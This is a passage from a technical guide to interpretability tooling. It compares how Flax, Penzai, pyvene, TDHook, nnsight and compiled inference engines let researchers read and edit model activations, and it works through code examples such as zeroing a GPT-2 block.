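The `capture_intermediates` option also stores the output of every layer's `__call__` method, and a filter can limit it to certain layers. Like PyTorch module hooks, it misses values computed between layers. In an example from Flax's *Extracting intermediate values*, a model adds the outputs of two layers, and the sum doesn't appear in the collection unless the developer saves it with `sow`. If the caller doesn't make the collection mutable, `sow` does nothing and gives no warning.

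The newer interface, NNX, has replaced this option with `nnx.capture`. According to Flax's NNX guide, `nnx.capture` attaches an empty buffer to every module before the run, lets `sow` fill the buffers, and removes them afterwards. With `method_outputs=nnx.Intermediate`, it stores the output of every method in every module. Each call to a module adds an entry, so a layer that runs twice has two saved values.

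NNX also has a `perturb` method, meant for computing gradients, which adds a tensor of zeros, δ, to an activation x. Because the rest of the model computes with x + δ, the gradient with respect to δ equals the gradient with respect to x. The method also allows interventions. Setting δ to a steering vector steers the model, and setting it to −x, using the value of x from an earlier run of the same prompt, zeroes the activation. But the developer has to put the `perturb` call in the model's code, and the code after it must use the value it returns.

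Linen allows edits from outside through method interceptors, functions that wrap every method call:

```python
import flax.linen as nn

def zero_block(next_fun, args, kwargs, context):
    out = next_fun(*args, **kwargs)
    if (context.module.name == "block_0"
            and context.method_name == "__call__"):
        return jnp.zeros_like(out)
    return out

with nn.intercept_methods(zero_block):
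    y = model.apply(variables, tokens)
```

This works much like a forward hook. A change to Flax by a-googler, *Change nn.Module.sow to enable interventions at sown values using intercept_methods*, extended it to sown values, provided the layer uses what `sow` returns. Interceptors still have the caching problem. If the program compiled the model before entering the `with` block, JAX runs the cached version and the edit has no effect. Putting the `with` block inside the compiled function avoids this.

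### Interpreting the traced program

JAX can also show the operations it recorded. For a function `g` that returns `(x + 1) * 2`, `jax.make_jaxpr(g)(3.0)` prints:

```
{ lambda ; a:f32[]. let
    b:f32[] = add a 1.0:f32[]
    c:f32[] = mul b 2.0:f32[]
  in (c,) }
```

This listing is a jaxpr, JAX's counterpart to the graph that torch.fx produces. Each line applies one basic operation, or primitive. A short interpreter can run the lines one by one and pass each result to a function that may save or replace it:

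```python
from jax.extend.core import Literal

def run(closed, args, edit):
    env = dict(zip(closed.jaxpr.constvars, closed.consts))
    env.update(zip(closed.jaxpr.invars, args))
    read = lambda v: v.val if isinstance(v, Literal) else env[v]
    for eqn in closed.jaxpr.eqns:
        out = eqn.primitive.bind(*map(read, eqn.invars), **eqn.params)
        outs = out if eqn.primitive.multiple_results else [out]
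        env.update(zip(eqn.outvars, edit(eqn, outs)))
    return [read(v) for v in closed.jaxpr.outvars]

def edit(eqn, outs):
    if eqn.primitive.name == "add":
        return [0 * o for o in outs]
    return outs

x = jnp.float32(3.0)
print(run(jax.make_jaxpr(g)(x), [x], edit))   # 0.0 instead of 8.0
```

The interpreter consists of JAX operations, so `jax.jit` can compile it together with the edit. The interpreter can access values that Flax's capture misses, such as the sum of two layers' outputs, without changes to the model's code.

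Finding the right line is harder. A transformer's jaxpr has hundreds or thousands of lines, and its variable names are only letters. Some primitives contain their own jaxpr, which this simple interpreter runs as a single step. Many JAX models loop over their blocks with `jax.lax.scan`, so the jaxpr contains the code for a block only once. An interpreter would have to enter the loop and count its iterations to zero block 0 alone.

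### Penzai

Penzai avoids these problems by making the model easy to edit. Daniel Johnson, then at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, wrote it for research on trained models. *Penzai + Treescope* (Johnson, 2024) describes a model as a data structure that contains every step of its forward pass. PyTorch instead defines the order of the steps in the code of `forward`, which a program can't easily change.

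A Penzai model consists of small layers such as `Linear` and `Softmax`, joined by layers called combinators. `Sequential` runs its children in order, for instance, and `Residual` adds the result of its children to their input. The `Attention` combinator only passes queries, keys and values between its children, which do all the calculations. The softmax is therefore a separate object in the model, and these lines make a copy of the model with a new layer after every attention pattern:

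```python
attention = pz.select(model).at_instances_of(pz.nn.Attention)
patterns = attention.at_instances_of(pz.nn.Softmax)
edited = patterns.insert_after(new_layer)
```

Layers take one main input and pass on shared information, such as token positions, as keyword arguments. This convention lets a new layer fit almost anywhere. Array dimensions have names like `heads` and `seq`, so an edit to head 3 doesn't depend on the order of the dimensions.

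The companion library Treescope displays the model in a notebook as a collapsible tree, with small pictures of the weights. Inserted layers appear in the tree, so a researcher can see whether an edit is in the right place before running the model. Clicking a part copies the path that selects it. Treescope also displays PyTorch models, but Penzai's editing tools don't work on them.

### The Eiffel Tower task in Penzai

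Penzai's *Guide* lists loaders for Gemma, Llama, Mistral and GPT-NeoX models, but none for GPT-2. The closest substitute is Pythia-160m, a GPT-NeoX model that also has 12 blocks and 768 numbers per token:

```python
import transformers
from penzai import pz
from penzai.models.transformer import model_parts, variants

name = "EleutherAI/pythia-160m"
tok = transformers.AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
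model = variants.gpt_neox.gpt_neox_from_huggingface_model(
    transformers.GPTNeoXForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name))
ids = tok("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of")["input_ids"]
tokens = pz.nx.wrap(jnp.array(ids)).tag("seq")
positions = pz.nx.wrap(jnp.arange(len(ids))).tag("seq")

@pz.pytree_dataclass
class Save(pz.nn.Layer):
    store: pz.StateVariable
    def __call__(self, h, **_side_inputs):
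        self.store.value = [*self.store.value, h]
        return h

@pz.pytree_dataclass
class Zero(pz.nn.Layer):
    def __call__(self, x, **_side_inputs):
        return 0 * x

def predict(m):
    logits = m(tokens, token_positions=positions)
    last = logits[{"seq": -1}].unwrap("vocabulary")
    return tok.decode(int(last.argmax()))

blocks = pz.select(model).at_instances_of(model_parts.TransformerBlock)
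block6 = pz.StateVariable(value=[], label="block 6")
reader = blocks.pick_nth_selected(6).insert_after(Save(block6))
zeroed = blocks.pick_nth_selected(0).insert_after(Zero())

print(predict(reader))
print(predict(zeroed))
```

`reader` and `zeroed` are new models that share their weights with `model`, which is unchanged. There is no hook to remove, and the program can keep and compare all three models. The check from the first section still works. The logits of `zeroed` should be the same at every position because Pythia encodes positions only by rotating queries and keys.

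The design also avoids the stale edits that affect interceptors. If a program passes the model to a compiled function as an argument, JAX recompiles the function whenever the model's structure changes, such as when a researcher inserts a layer. A steering vector stored as an array in the inserted layer can change between runs without recompilation. Saving activations in compiled code takes an extra step because `Save` changes a variable. Penzai's `stateless_call` takes the old values of such variables and returns the new ones, so the function again returns the activation as an extra output.

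### Patching and linearising with inserted layers

Activation patching normally takes one run to save a value and another to insert it. Penzai can do both in one run by putting the clean and corrupted prompts in the same batch, along a dimension called `worlds`. The layer described in Penzai's *RewireComputationPaths* copies activations from one world to another where the user inserts it. It can also set a world's activation to zero, so a batch with two copies of the Eiffel Tower prompt could run the clean and zeroed versions together. This method doesn't require storing activations, but the batch grows with each additional world, and the prompts must have the same length after padding.

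Another layer, `LinearizeAndAdjust`, replaces part of a model with a linear approximation. For a layer f, a reference input a and a new input b, it computes

f(a) + J(a)(b − a)

where J(a) is the matrix of derivatives of f at a. JAX calculates the product directly with `jax.jvp`, without building the matrix. A researcher can use this on an MLP to test how much of a patch's effect depends on the MLP's nonlinear behaviour. If the effect stays about the same with the approximation in place, the nonlinearity hardly matters for that patch.

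### Johnson's objections to hooks

Johnson argues that hooks make users manage global state, meaning changes to the model that persist outside the code that made them. This is a fair criticism of plain PyTorch hooks, but context managers and TransformerLens' `run_with_hooks` remove the hooks automatically. Penzai also has mutable state. Its first version had no mutable variables, but Penzai's *Changes in the V2 API* explains that the redesign introduced them to make the library simpler to use. The `Save` layer above adds another entry on each run, so after a second prompt, `block6.value[0]` still holds the activation from the first.

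Johnson's claim that TransformerLens supports neither efficient sampling nor computation on several devices was too strong even in 2024. `HookedTransformer` could already cache keys and values and spread its layers over several GPUs, although it wasn't built for speed. Any such limitation was specific to that library, since interp-engine offers hook points inside a fast serving engine.

The paper also points out that users must find an activation before they can change it, and that each tool has its own names. Penzai uses consistent names across the models it supports, and selecting layers by type helps when an edit applies to every layer of that type. But Penzai gets this consistency by rewriting each model in its own layers, as `HookedTransformer` did, which carries the same risk of conversion errors. According to its release notes, Penzai 0.2.4 fixed the rotation of queries and keys in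 converted Llama and Mistral models, an error much like the one TransformerLens had with Llama 3.1.

The strongest argument for Penzai is that it makes replacing a component as easy as reading its output. PyTorch users can also replace a module by assigning a new one to the same attribute, but this changes the original model and works only for parts that the model's developers made into modules.

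### Maintenance and available models in 2026

Penzai's development has slowed. As of late November 2026, the latest release on the Python Package Index was version 0.2.5, from April 2025, which only fixed a broken test. The project says it is not an officially supported Google product. The documentation for the released version covers Gemma 1 and 2, while the development version adds Gemma 3, so users who want that model have to install the code from the repository. The most recent Treescope release listed on piwheels, an index of Python packages, is from August 2025. New versions of JAX or Hugging Face's library may break Penzai, so researchers who depend on it should record the versions they use.

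JAX and Flax are active, and new models continue to appear in them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* library runs Gemma 4, and MaxText, a library for training large models, has added Qwen3.5. Penzai has no loader for either model. Hugging Face's library dropped its Flax versions of GPT-2 and other models in version 5.

Penzai supports four model families, far fewer than TransformerLens. For a model that exists in both JAX and PyTorch, PyTorch is usually the more practical choice because its tools cover more models and have more users. Penzai suits experiments that replace whole components of a supported model or combine many edits, especially on Google's TPUs. A team whose model exists only in Flax can read layer outputs with the built-in capture functions. To make edits, it can use interceptors in Linen or replace submodules in NNX as Flax's *Model surgery* describes.

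## Writing an intervention first and running it later

Penzai represents an experiment as an edited copy of the model. Several PyTorch tools keep the model unchanged and represent the experiment as a separate object, which a program can store, check and send to another machine before the experiment runs.

### Why hooks make experiments hard to share

In the hook version of the Eiffel Tower task, the function `zeroed` contains the edit, another line attaches it to block 0, and the result also depends on when the program registers and removes each hook. Anyone repeating the experiment needs the whole script, compatible libraries and a machine that can hold the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that this is mainly a code organisation problem for small models, but that with large models it also makes every researcher responsible for deploying the model.

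"NNsight and NDIF: Democratizing Access to Open-Weight Foundation Model Internals" sets three requirements for a better system for running experiments on models. Experiment code should be separate from the code that runs the model. Users should be able to express anything they could do with PyTorch on their own machine. Many users should also be able to run experiments safely on one loaded copy of a model, which is what the remote service NDIF is for.

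### Interventions as configuration in pyvene

The simplest way to store an experiment is to describe it in a fixed set of fields. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, took this approach because they found that existing intervention code often belonged to single projects and was hard to extend, maintain and share. In pyvene, the user describes an intervention with these settings:

| Setting | Where the user gives it | Example |
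|---|---|---|
| Layer | Configuration | `"layer": 0` |
| Component | Configuration | `"component": "mlp_output"` |
| Type of intervention | Configuration | `VanillaIntervention` (replace), `AdditionIntervention` (add), `CollectIntervention` (read) |
| Trainable or not | Follows from the type | `LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention` is trainable |
| Token positions | Call to the model | `unit_locations={"base": 3}` |
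| Entries of the vector | Call to the model | `subspaces=[10, 11, 12]` |
| New value | Usually the call to the model | A tensor, or a second prompt to copy from |

With `model`, `tok` and `ids` from the section on hooks, the zeroing half of the Eiffel Tower task looks roughly like this:

```python
import torch
import pyvene as pv

config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "layer": 0, "component": "block_output",
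    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention})
zero_block = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=model)
result = zero_block(
    base=ids, unit_locations={"base": list(range(10))},
    source_representations=torch.zeros(768))
print(tok.decode(result[-1].logits[0, -1].argmax()))
```

`IntervenableModel` turns the configuration into ordinary hooks, some for saving activations and some for setting them. Its `save` method writes the intervention to disk or uploads it to Hugging Face's model hub, where other researchers can load it.

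Sharing is most useful for interventions with trained parameters. One of these types swaps a single direction of an activation between two prompts. If b is the activation for the base prompt, s the activation for the source prompt and r a vector of length one, the new activation is

b + (r·s − r·b) r

Training adjusts r until the swap has the intended effect, for example until "The capital of Spain is" continues with " Rome" when the source prompt is about Italy. Wu and colleagues used this method to look for where the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model represents gender, with sentences such as "John walked because he". Linear probes reached 100% accuracy at almost every layer and position, but the trained swap worked in far fewer places. They conclude that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal role in the task. But the experiment used only 57 names, so a probe with thousands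 of weights could also reach 100% by memorising them, unless the researchers tested it on new names.

A configuration can describe only the interventions its fields allow. For anything else, such as multiplying an activation by 0.3, the user has to write a new Python class, and anyone who loads the configuration also needs that class. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that supporting complex schemes makes pyvene less efficient.

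The pyvene paper also states that ordinary hooks fail on recurrent networks, which call the same module at every time step. pyvene tracks the time step and runs the hook only at the chosen one. A counter inside an ordinary hook does the same, so pyvene only makes this more convenient.

### Getting and setting in TDHook

TDHook replaces the configuration with a series of requests. For the Eiffel Tower task, the user would wrap the model, open a run context with the prompt, and then ask to set block 0's output to zero and read block 6's output. These requests register hooks, and a request to read returns a placeholder (Poupart, 2025). The model runs when the context closes, and the hooks fill the placeholders. The user can then retrieve block 6's output as a tensor.

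Poupart designed TDHook for models with several inputs or outputs, such as a chess network that scores both the possible moves and the chance of winning. It includes more than 25 ready-made interpretability methods, whereas nnsight and pyvene have none by his count. He chose which features to compare in order to highlight TDHook's strengths, but he also recommends pyvene for large sweeps over configurations and nnsight for remote experiments.

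### The intervention graph

The authors of nnsight wanted users to write normal PyTorch code and still get an object that they could store. Their solution was the intervention graph, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define in terms of the model's own graph:

C = (V, A, E), with E ⊆ (V × A) ∪ (A × V)

V contains values, A contains operations, and E contains edges. Each edge runs from a value to an operation that uses it or from an operation to the value it produces. In nnsight, the operations are PyTorch modules. The graph has no cycles.

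The experiment's own calculations form a second graph of the same kind, the intervention component C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of edges connect it to the model:

- Getters, G ⊆ V × A′, pass values from the model to the experiment.
- Setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, pass values from the experiment to the model.

Adding these edges is called interleaving. If h₀ and h₆ are the outputs of blocks 0 and 6, the Eiffel Tower task in a single run needs three edges:

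| Edge | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| h₀ → `zeros_like` | Getter | Gives the shape for a tensor of zeros, z |
| z → block 1 | Setter | Makes block 1 use z |
| h₆ → `save` | Getter | Keeps the output of block 6 |

The definition only adds edges, so block 1 would have both h₀ and z as inputs. In practice, a setter has to replace h₀ with z.

The first version of nnsight could store this graph as JSON, a common text format, so researchers could keep it under version control or send it to a server.

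### Which graphs can run

Some combinations of getters and setters are impossible. No program can calculate a new output for block 0 from the output of block 6 in the same run, because block 0's output has to be computed first. To exclude such cases, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues require that, for every getter (vᵢ, a′ⱼ) and every setter (v′ₖ, aₗ), there is no directed path from aₗ to vᵢ or from v′ₖ to a′ⱼ.

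Read literally, this rule forbids the Eiffel Tower task, because the setter leads into block 1, the second getter starts at h₆, and the model has a path from block 1 to h₆. It also forbids the paper's own first example, which sets three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to 10 and then saves the model's output. The edit makes the model continue "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". In almost every intervention experiment, researchers read something downstream of the edit to measure its effect.

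The rule is meant to keep the combined graph free of cycles, and requiring only that is enough. If the model's graph, the intervention components, the getters and the setters together contain no directed cycle, a program can order the operations so that each one comes after the operations it depends on. The zeros in the task don't depend on h₆, so there is no cycle.

With one getter and one setter, a cycle requires both a path from aₗ to vᵢ in the model and a path from a′ⱼ to v′ₖ in the experiment. The published rule therefore reverses the second path, and it should use "and" instead of "or".

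Checking one pair of modules at a time can miss a cycle. For example, Llama's MLP has two parallel projections, `gate_proj` and `up_proj`. Suppose one edit calculates the input of `gate_proj` from the output of `up_proj`, and another does the reverse. Either edit would work alone, but together they form a cycle, so a tool has to check the whole graph.

### How the first version recorded an experiment

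To build the graph, nnsight creates an object called an Envoy for each module. In the first version, reading `.output` on an Envoy returned a proxy like those in torch.fx, and each operation on it added a node to the intervention graph. The library covered 217 basic PyTorch tensor operations.

When the `with` block ended, nnsight put hooks on the modules that the code had used, ran the model and removed the hooks. Each hook executed the part of the graph that depended on its module. nnsight freed a value as soon as no later node needed it, and calling `.save()` added a node that prevented this.

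nnsight could record an experiment without loading the model's weights. It first built a "meta" model, which contains only the shapes and number formats of the parameters, and loaded the weights when it had to run the model. A laptop could therefore record an experiment on a model far too large for it to run.

*NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a PyTorch forum post by NNsight's developers, explains why they used `with` blocks. They had considered an interface similar to Penzai's but thought complex changes would be easier to read as ordinary PyTorch code. The post's example forces a few MLP neurons in Llama 2 7B to activate. It puts each of three prompts into a batch twice and edits only the second copies, so one run gives both the normal and the changed answers.

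As in torch.fx, an `if` statement couldn't test the value of a proxy. The paper's longer examples use nnsight's own versions of loops, lists and printing, because Python's versions would have run while nnsight was still recording.

### Debugging code that runs later

Deferred execution also makes debugging harder, as it did in the first version of TensorFlow. If a line adds a vector of 767 numbers to one of 768, the error appears only when the model runs, not when the line is recorded. With a large model, that may be after a long wait for the model to load.

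nnsight's first answer was to run the model on fake tensors, as `torch.export` does. With scanning switched on, nnsight made such a pass before recording, so users could look up the shape of any module's output. With validation also on, it tried each operation on the fake tensors as the user's code added it to the graph. The vector of 767 numbers would then cause an error at the right line, before the real model ran.

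These checks miss mistakes that don't change tensor shapes, such as editing the wrong layer or token, or editing columns 193 to 256 instead of 192 to 255 for head 3. To find such mistakes, a researcher usually has to look at real values.

### From proxies to real tensors

A later redesign gives the user's code real tensors. The documentation of nnsight 0.6.2 describes how it works, and for the Eiffel Tower task the steps are:

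1. nnsight extracts the source code of the `with` block and leaves the block without executing it.
2. It runs that code in a separate worker thread. When the code reads the output of block 0, the thread pauses.
3. The model runs until it reaches block 0, where a PyTorch hook passes the real output to the thread.
4. The thread sets the tensor to zero and continues to the next request, the output of block 6. It pauses again while the model continues from block 0 with the zeros.

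Code in the block can now print a tensor's values or use them in an `if` statement. nnsight can still scan for tensor shapes, which is useful before a run that needs a lot of compute.

The new design requires code to request modules in the order in which the model runs them. With proxies, each request became a node attached to its module, so a user could request block 6 before block 0. If the code does that now, block 0 has already finished by the time the thread continues. The documentation describes the result as a deadlock in one place and as an `OutOfOrderError` in its troubleshooting table. The rule makes cycles impossible, because the code can't get a value from block 6 in time to change block 0, but it also rules out harmless requests that are in the wrong order.

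The redesign also gives up some of the original idea, because Python source code is harder than a graph for another program to inspect or optimise before the experiment runs.

The redesign was in place by the end of 2025. The release notes for nnsight 0.5.13, dated 19 December, list an option to cache the source code of a `with` block, and version 0.5.14 added the warning about order to the documentation in January 2026. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025 and describes the older design, so its explanation of proxies no longer matches the package.

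### The Eiffel Tower task in nnsight 0.8.4

The current version, 0.8.4, dates from November 2026. In this version, the task is:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
tok = model.tokenizer
prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"

with model.trace(prompt):
    block6 = model.transformer.h[6].output.save()
    clean = model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()

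with model.trace(prompt):
    model.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0
    edited = model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()

print(block6.shape, tok.decode(clean), tok.decode(edited))
```

The argument `dispatch=True` loads the weights immediately. Values are available after the block only if the code calls `.save()` on them. As with hooks, saving doesn't copy a tensor, so a later in-place edit can change the saved value unless the code calls `.clone()` first.

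Code from older nnsight tutorials may need updating. Example code in the 0.6.2 documentation zeroed `h[0].output[0]` because a GPT-2 block returned a tuple. According to nnsight's current documentation, the block returns a plain tensor, so the old line now has the `output[0]` mistake described in the section on hooks.

The `generate` method extends this to text generation. A loop over `tracer.iter[:5]` exposes the activations at each of the first five steps, so a researcher can steer the model at every step or only one. The documentation recommends setting a limit because code after an unlimited loop never runs. The `edit` method leaves the original model unchanged and creates a version that applies an intervention on every run.

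### Patching between two prompts and taking a gradient

This activation patching example copies the residual stream at the last token after block 8 from a sentence about Rome into the sentence about Paris:

```python
layer = model.transformer.h[8]
paris, rome = tok.encode(" Paris")[0], tok.encode(" Rome")[0]

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in the city of"):
    source = layer.output[:, -1].save()

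with model.trace(prompt):
    layer.output[:, -1] = source
    patched = model.output.logits[0, -1].save()

print(patched[rome] - patched[paris])
```

Copying only the last token avoids having to match up "Colosseum" and "Eiffel Tower", which may have different numbers of tokens. A simple way to check the patch is to use `h[11]` in place of `h[8]`. The patched scores should then equal those for the Colosseum sentence, up to rounding, because no step after the last block moves information between tokens.

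nnsight can also group the two runs in a session. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues introduced sessions mainly for remote work, where the saved activation would otherwise have to travel to the user's computer and back. If the prompts should share one forward pass, the user can put each in its own `invoke` block, which sees only the rows of the batch that belong to that prompt.

A gradient gives the linear estimate described in the first section:

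```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    h = layer.output.save()
    logits = model.output.logits[0, -1]
    diff = (logits[rome] - logits[paris]).save()
    with diff.backward():
        grad = h.grad.save()

estimate = ((source - h[:, -1]) * grad[:, -1]).sum()
actual = patched[rome] - patched[paris] - diff
print(estimate, actual)
```

`actual` is the change that patching produced, so comparing it with `estimate` shows how accurate the approximation is for this edit. Gradients are available only inside the `backward` block. Code that reads several of them should start with the latest layer, because the backward pass goes through the model in reverse.

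### How fast the libraries were in 2025

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared nnsight with baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens on a machine with four H100 GPUs. They measured the time to load each model and the time to run activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences of the John and Mary type. The average times in seconds were:

| Library | GPT-2 XL, load | GPT-2 XL, patch | Gemma 7B, load | Gemma 7B, patch | Llama 3.1 8B, load | Llama 3.1 8B, patch |
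|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.15 | 0.073 | 6.11 | 0.220 | 4.53 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.14 | 0.074 | 6.26 | 0.222 | 5.74 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 8.99 | 0.205 | 21.56 | 0.208 | 20.63 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.53 | 0.073 | 6.35 | 0.227 | 5.99 | 0.335 |

For the two larger models, patching took less than 10% longer with the slowest library than with the fastest. The paper concludes that researchers with their own hardware should choose a library by its features and how well it fits their existing code.

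It mentions one exception, the slow loading in TransformerLens, which it attributes to converting weights to a standard format. The table also shows a second exception, on GPT-2 XL, where patching in TransformerLens took nearly three times as long as in the other libraries and about as long as it did on the much larger Gemma 7B. One possible reason is that GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks, each with many hook points, so running the Python code may have taken longer than the GPU calculations.

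These figures are out of date for at least two of the libraries. By default, TransformerLens now runs Hugging Face's models without converting the weights, which should remove much of the loading time. nnsight has replaced the proxy system that the researchers measured. Its release notes for version 0.5.13 report faster execution, especially with many interventions, but give no figures. According to the notes, support for calling `.save()` on any Python object and for sharing variables between `invoke` blocks slows execution. Users can switch off both features.

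## Capturing values from compiled and fused code

The four libraries in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' speed test all ran models in eager mode, so the test didn't compare hooked models with models running at full speed. Inference engines run models faster by compiling them, replaying recorded GPU work and combining many steps into single GPU programs, called kernels. Hooks need Python to run at every module and the GPU to store each module's output in memory. These optimisations remove one or both of those conditions.

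### Hooks in compiled models

In eager mode, computing 2x + 1 takes two kernels. The first writes 2x to the GPU's main memory, and the second reads it back to add 1. `torch.compile` can fuse them into one kernel that adds 1 without first writing 2x to memory. This fusion saves time because moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic, but it also means a tool can't read 2x from memory.

PyTorch's compiler used to ignore module hooks. Constable (2023) explains in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* that the compiler now traces each module's `__call__` method and compiles any forward hooks it finds there. The user has to register the hooks before compiling the model and leave them unchanged afterwards. By default, PyTorch saves time by not checking whether they have changed.

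This default breaks the hook version of the Eiffel Tower task. If the user compiles the model at the start, PyTorch traces it during the first run, with the reading hook on block 6. The script then removes that hook and registers the one that zeroes block 0, but PyTorch reuses the compiled code, so the second run still predicts " Paris" without an error message. Setting `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` to `False` makes PyTorch check for changed hooks and recompile, which slows every run a little.

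Other hooks cause graph breaks. The compiler treats some modules, such as convolutions, as single steps without tracing their contents, and a hook on one of these makes the module run outside the compiled code. In the PyTorch forum thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, a user wanted hooks that call C code, which the compiler can't trace. Such a hook runs in ordinary Python between the compiled pieces if it is marked with `torch._dynamo.disable`. A reply suggested wrapping the C function as a custom operator instead, because the compiler can keep an operator in the graph as one step.

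Compilation also changes when backward hooks run. A compiled piece produces all its gradients at once, so the hooks on its modules run together at the end rather than layer by layer.

### CUDA graphs replay without Python

During text generation, each forward pass handles only one new token per request, and many kernels finish very quickly. According to *Foundry* (2026), a paper on reducing the start-up time of inference engines, launching these kernels one by one from the CPU can take a significant share of total time. Engines avoid this with CUDA graphs. They run the model once in a capture mode that records every kernel launch, and later launch the whole recording with a single command.

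Python code runs while a CUDA graph is being captured from it, but not when the graph is replayed. In an example from NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors*, part of a guide to CUDA graphs in PyTorch, a small model and its three submodules have forward hooks, but only the hook on the whole model runs.

The GPU work that a hook starts can still become part of the recording. This code uses `TinyAttention` from the section on graph tracing:

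```python
layer, x = layer.cuda(), x.cuda()
queries = torch.empty(1, 10, 8, device="cuda")
gate = torch.ones((), device="cuda")
calls = []

def capture(module, args, output):
    calls.append("called")
    queries.copy_(output)
    return output * gate

with torch.no_grad():
    layer(x)                     # warm-up
    layer.q.register_forward_hook(capture)
    graph = torch.cuda.CUDAGraph()
    with torch.cuda.graph(graph):
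        result = layer(x)

graph.replay()
gate.fill_(0)
graph.replay()
print(len(calls))                # 1
```

The hook runs only once, during capture, but the recording includes its copy and multiplication, so every replay writes the current queries to `queries`. After `gate.fill_(0)`, the layer continues with queries of zero, so each token attends equally to all tokens and the rows of `result` are identical up to rounding.

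The code changes `gate` in place because a CUDA graph refers to memory addresses, not Python variables. Assigning a new tensor to `gate` would not affect the replay. Ordinary Python numbers are also fixed at capture. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a graph that captured 2³ keeps returning 8 after the exponent changes to 4 and then 5. A steering strength stored as a Python number would be fixed in the same way, as with the global variable in JAX.

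Each replay also overwrites the previous results. Another NVIDIA example appends the output of each of three replays to a list. The list should contain 1, 2 and 5 but contains 5 three times, because every entry refers to the same memory. Cloning the output after each replay fixes this. If several graphs share a pool of memory, one graph can overwrite another's results. Other graphs won't overwrite a buffer that the program allocates before capture and keeps, like `queries`.

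### Attention patterns that never reach memory

Attention scores each key j against a query as s_j = q · k_j / √d, where d is the number of entries in the query. *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (2025) describes how FlashAttention-2, a widely used fused kernel, computes the exact attention output without storing the full grid of scores. The kernel processes queries and keys in blocks and keeps intermediate results in small, fast memory on the GPU chip.

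For each query, the kernel keeps the largest score so far, m, a running sum, ℓ, and a running total of the weighted value vectors, o. When it reaches a new block of keys J, it updates them as follows:

m′ = max(m, largest s_j in J)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(s_j − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(s_j − m′) v_j

The sums run over the keys in J. At the end, the attention output is o / ℓ. Subtracting the largest score prevents the exponentials from becoming too large for the number format, as *H-FA* (2025) explains.

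The final weight of key j is e^(s_j − m) / ℓ, which requires the values of m and ℓ after the last block. By then, the kernel has discarded the scores from earlier blocks, so the complete pattern never exists, even inside the kernel.

Mixture-of-experts layers have a similar problem. vLLM stores the weights of all experts in a layer in a few large tensors and processes them with fused kernels, so there is no module for each expert. A hook on the layer captures only the experts' combined output. To isolate one expert, a researcher can save the layer's input and the scores that select the experts, then apply that expert's weights separately.

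### Recomputing the pattern from queries and keys

The kernel takes queries and keys as ordinary tensors, so a tool can save them and recompute the pattern later. In GPT-2, the output of `transformer.h.6.attn.c_attn` contains both. If a hook has saved that output as `qkv`, this function returns the pattern of one head:

```python
def attention_pattern(qkv, head):
    q, k, _ = qkv.split(768, dim=-1)
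    cols = slice(64 * head, 64 * head + 64)
    scores = q[..., cols] @ k[..., cols].transpose(-2, -1) / 8
    future = torch.ones_like(scores).triu(1).bool()
    return scores.masked_fill(future, -torch.inf).softmax(-1)
```

Saving queries and keys also takes less space than saving attention patterns for long texts. At 1,024 tokens, the queries and keys in one GPT-2 block contain about 1.6 million numbers, compared with 12.6 million in the attention patterns. Below 128 tokens, the patterns are smaller.

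The recomputation has to include every step the model applies to its attention scores. For Llama, that means using the queries and keys after rotation and matching each group of query heads to its shared key head. During generation, the tool needs the keys of all earlier tokens as well as the newest query. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses recomputed patterns from selected heads to detect prompt injection, in which text in the input is written to override the model's instructions.

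Computing a single attention weight takes even less work. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) notes that FlashAttention stores one extra number for each query, L = m + log ℓ. The weight of key j, whose score is s_j, is e^(s_j − L), so a tool can compute it from the query, that key and L without processing the rest of the row. The paper also describes a modified kernel that calculates summaries, such as each row's largest weight and its entropy (how widely the attention spreads), during its normal pass over the scores. Other summaries, such as the total attention each token receives, require computing the scores a second time.

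Recomputing the pattern is enough to read it. To edit it, the researcher also has to average the value vectors using the new weights and replace the kernel's output with the result.

### Eager execution or capture on the GPU

The simplest way to regain access to the values is to turn the optimisations off. In vLLM, `enforce_eager=True` disables compilation and CUDA graphs, and Hugging Face's library lets users choose the slower attention code. Ordinary hooks then work again. This is usually the best choice for a small model or a few hundred prompts, since the lost speed matters little.

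A tool that has to run at full speed can make its reads and edits part of the GPU's work, as the `capture` hook does. *PreFT* (2026), a finetuning method that edits activations only while the model processes the prompt, does this in vLLM. Its developers wrote the edit directly into the model's `forward` method and stored the positions to edit in a buffer, which the compiled code reads on each run. They used ordinary tensor operations, which the compiler can fuse with the steps around them. They rejected a custom operator because it split the graph, which added more time than the operator saved.

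### How DMI-Lib moves activations off the GPU

DMI-Lib is a library for reading activations from models at close to their normal speed. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, describe how it works with Hugging Face's library and vLLM. Its access points are modules called HookPoints, like those in TransformerLens, and adding one to a model takes two lines of code. But instead of waiting for a Python hook, a DMI-Lib HookPoint calls a custom operator that starts a GPU kernel. A value then goes through these steps:

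1. Before the forward pass, the CPU prepares a queue that lists the tensors to expect, with their shapes, requests and token positions.
2. When the model reaches a HookPoint, the kernel copies the tensor into a ring buffer on the GPU. This is a fixed block of memory that the kernel fills in order, starting again at the beginning when it reaches the end.
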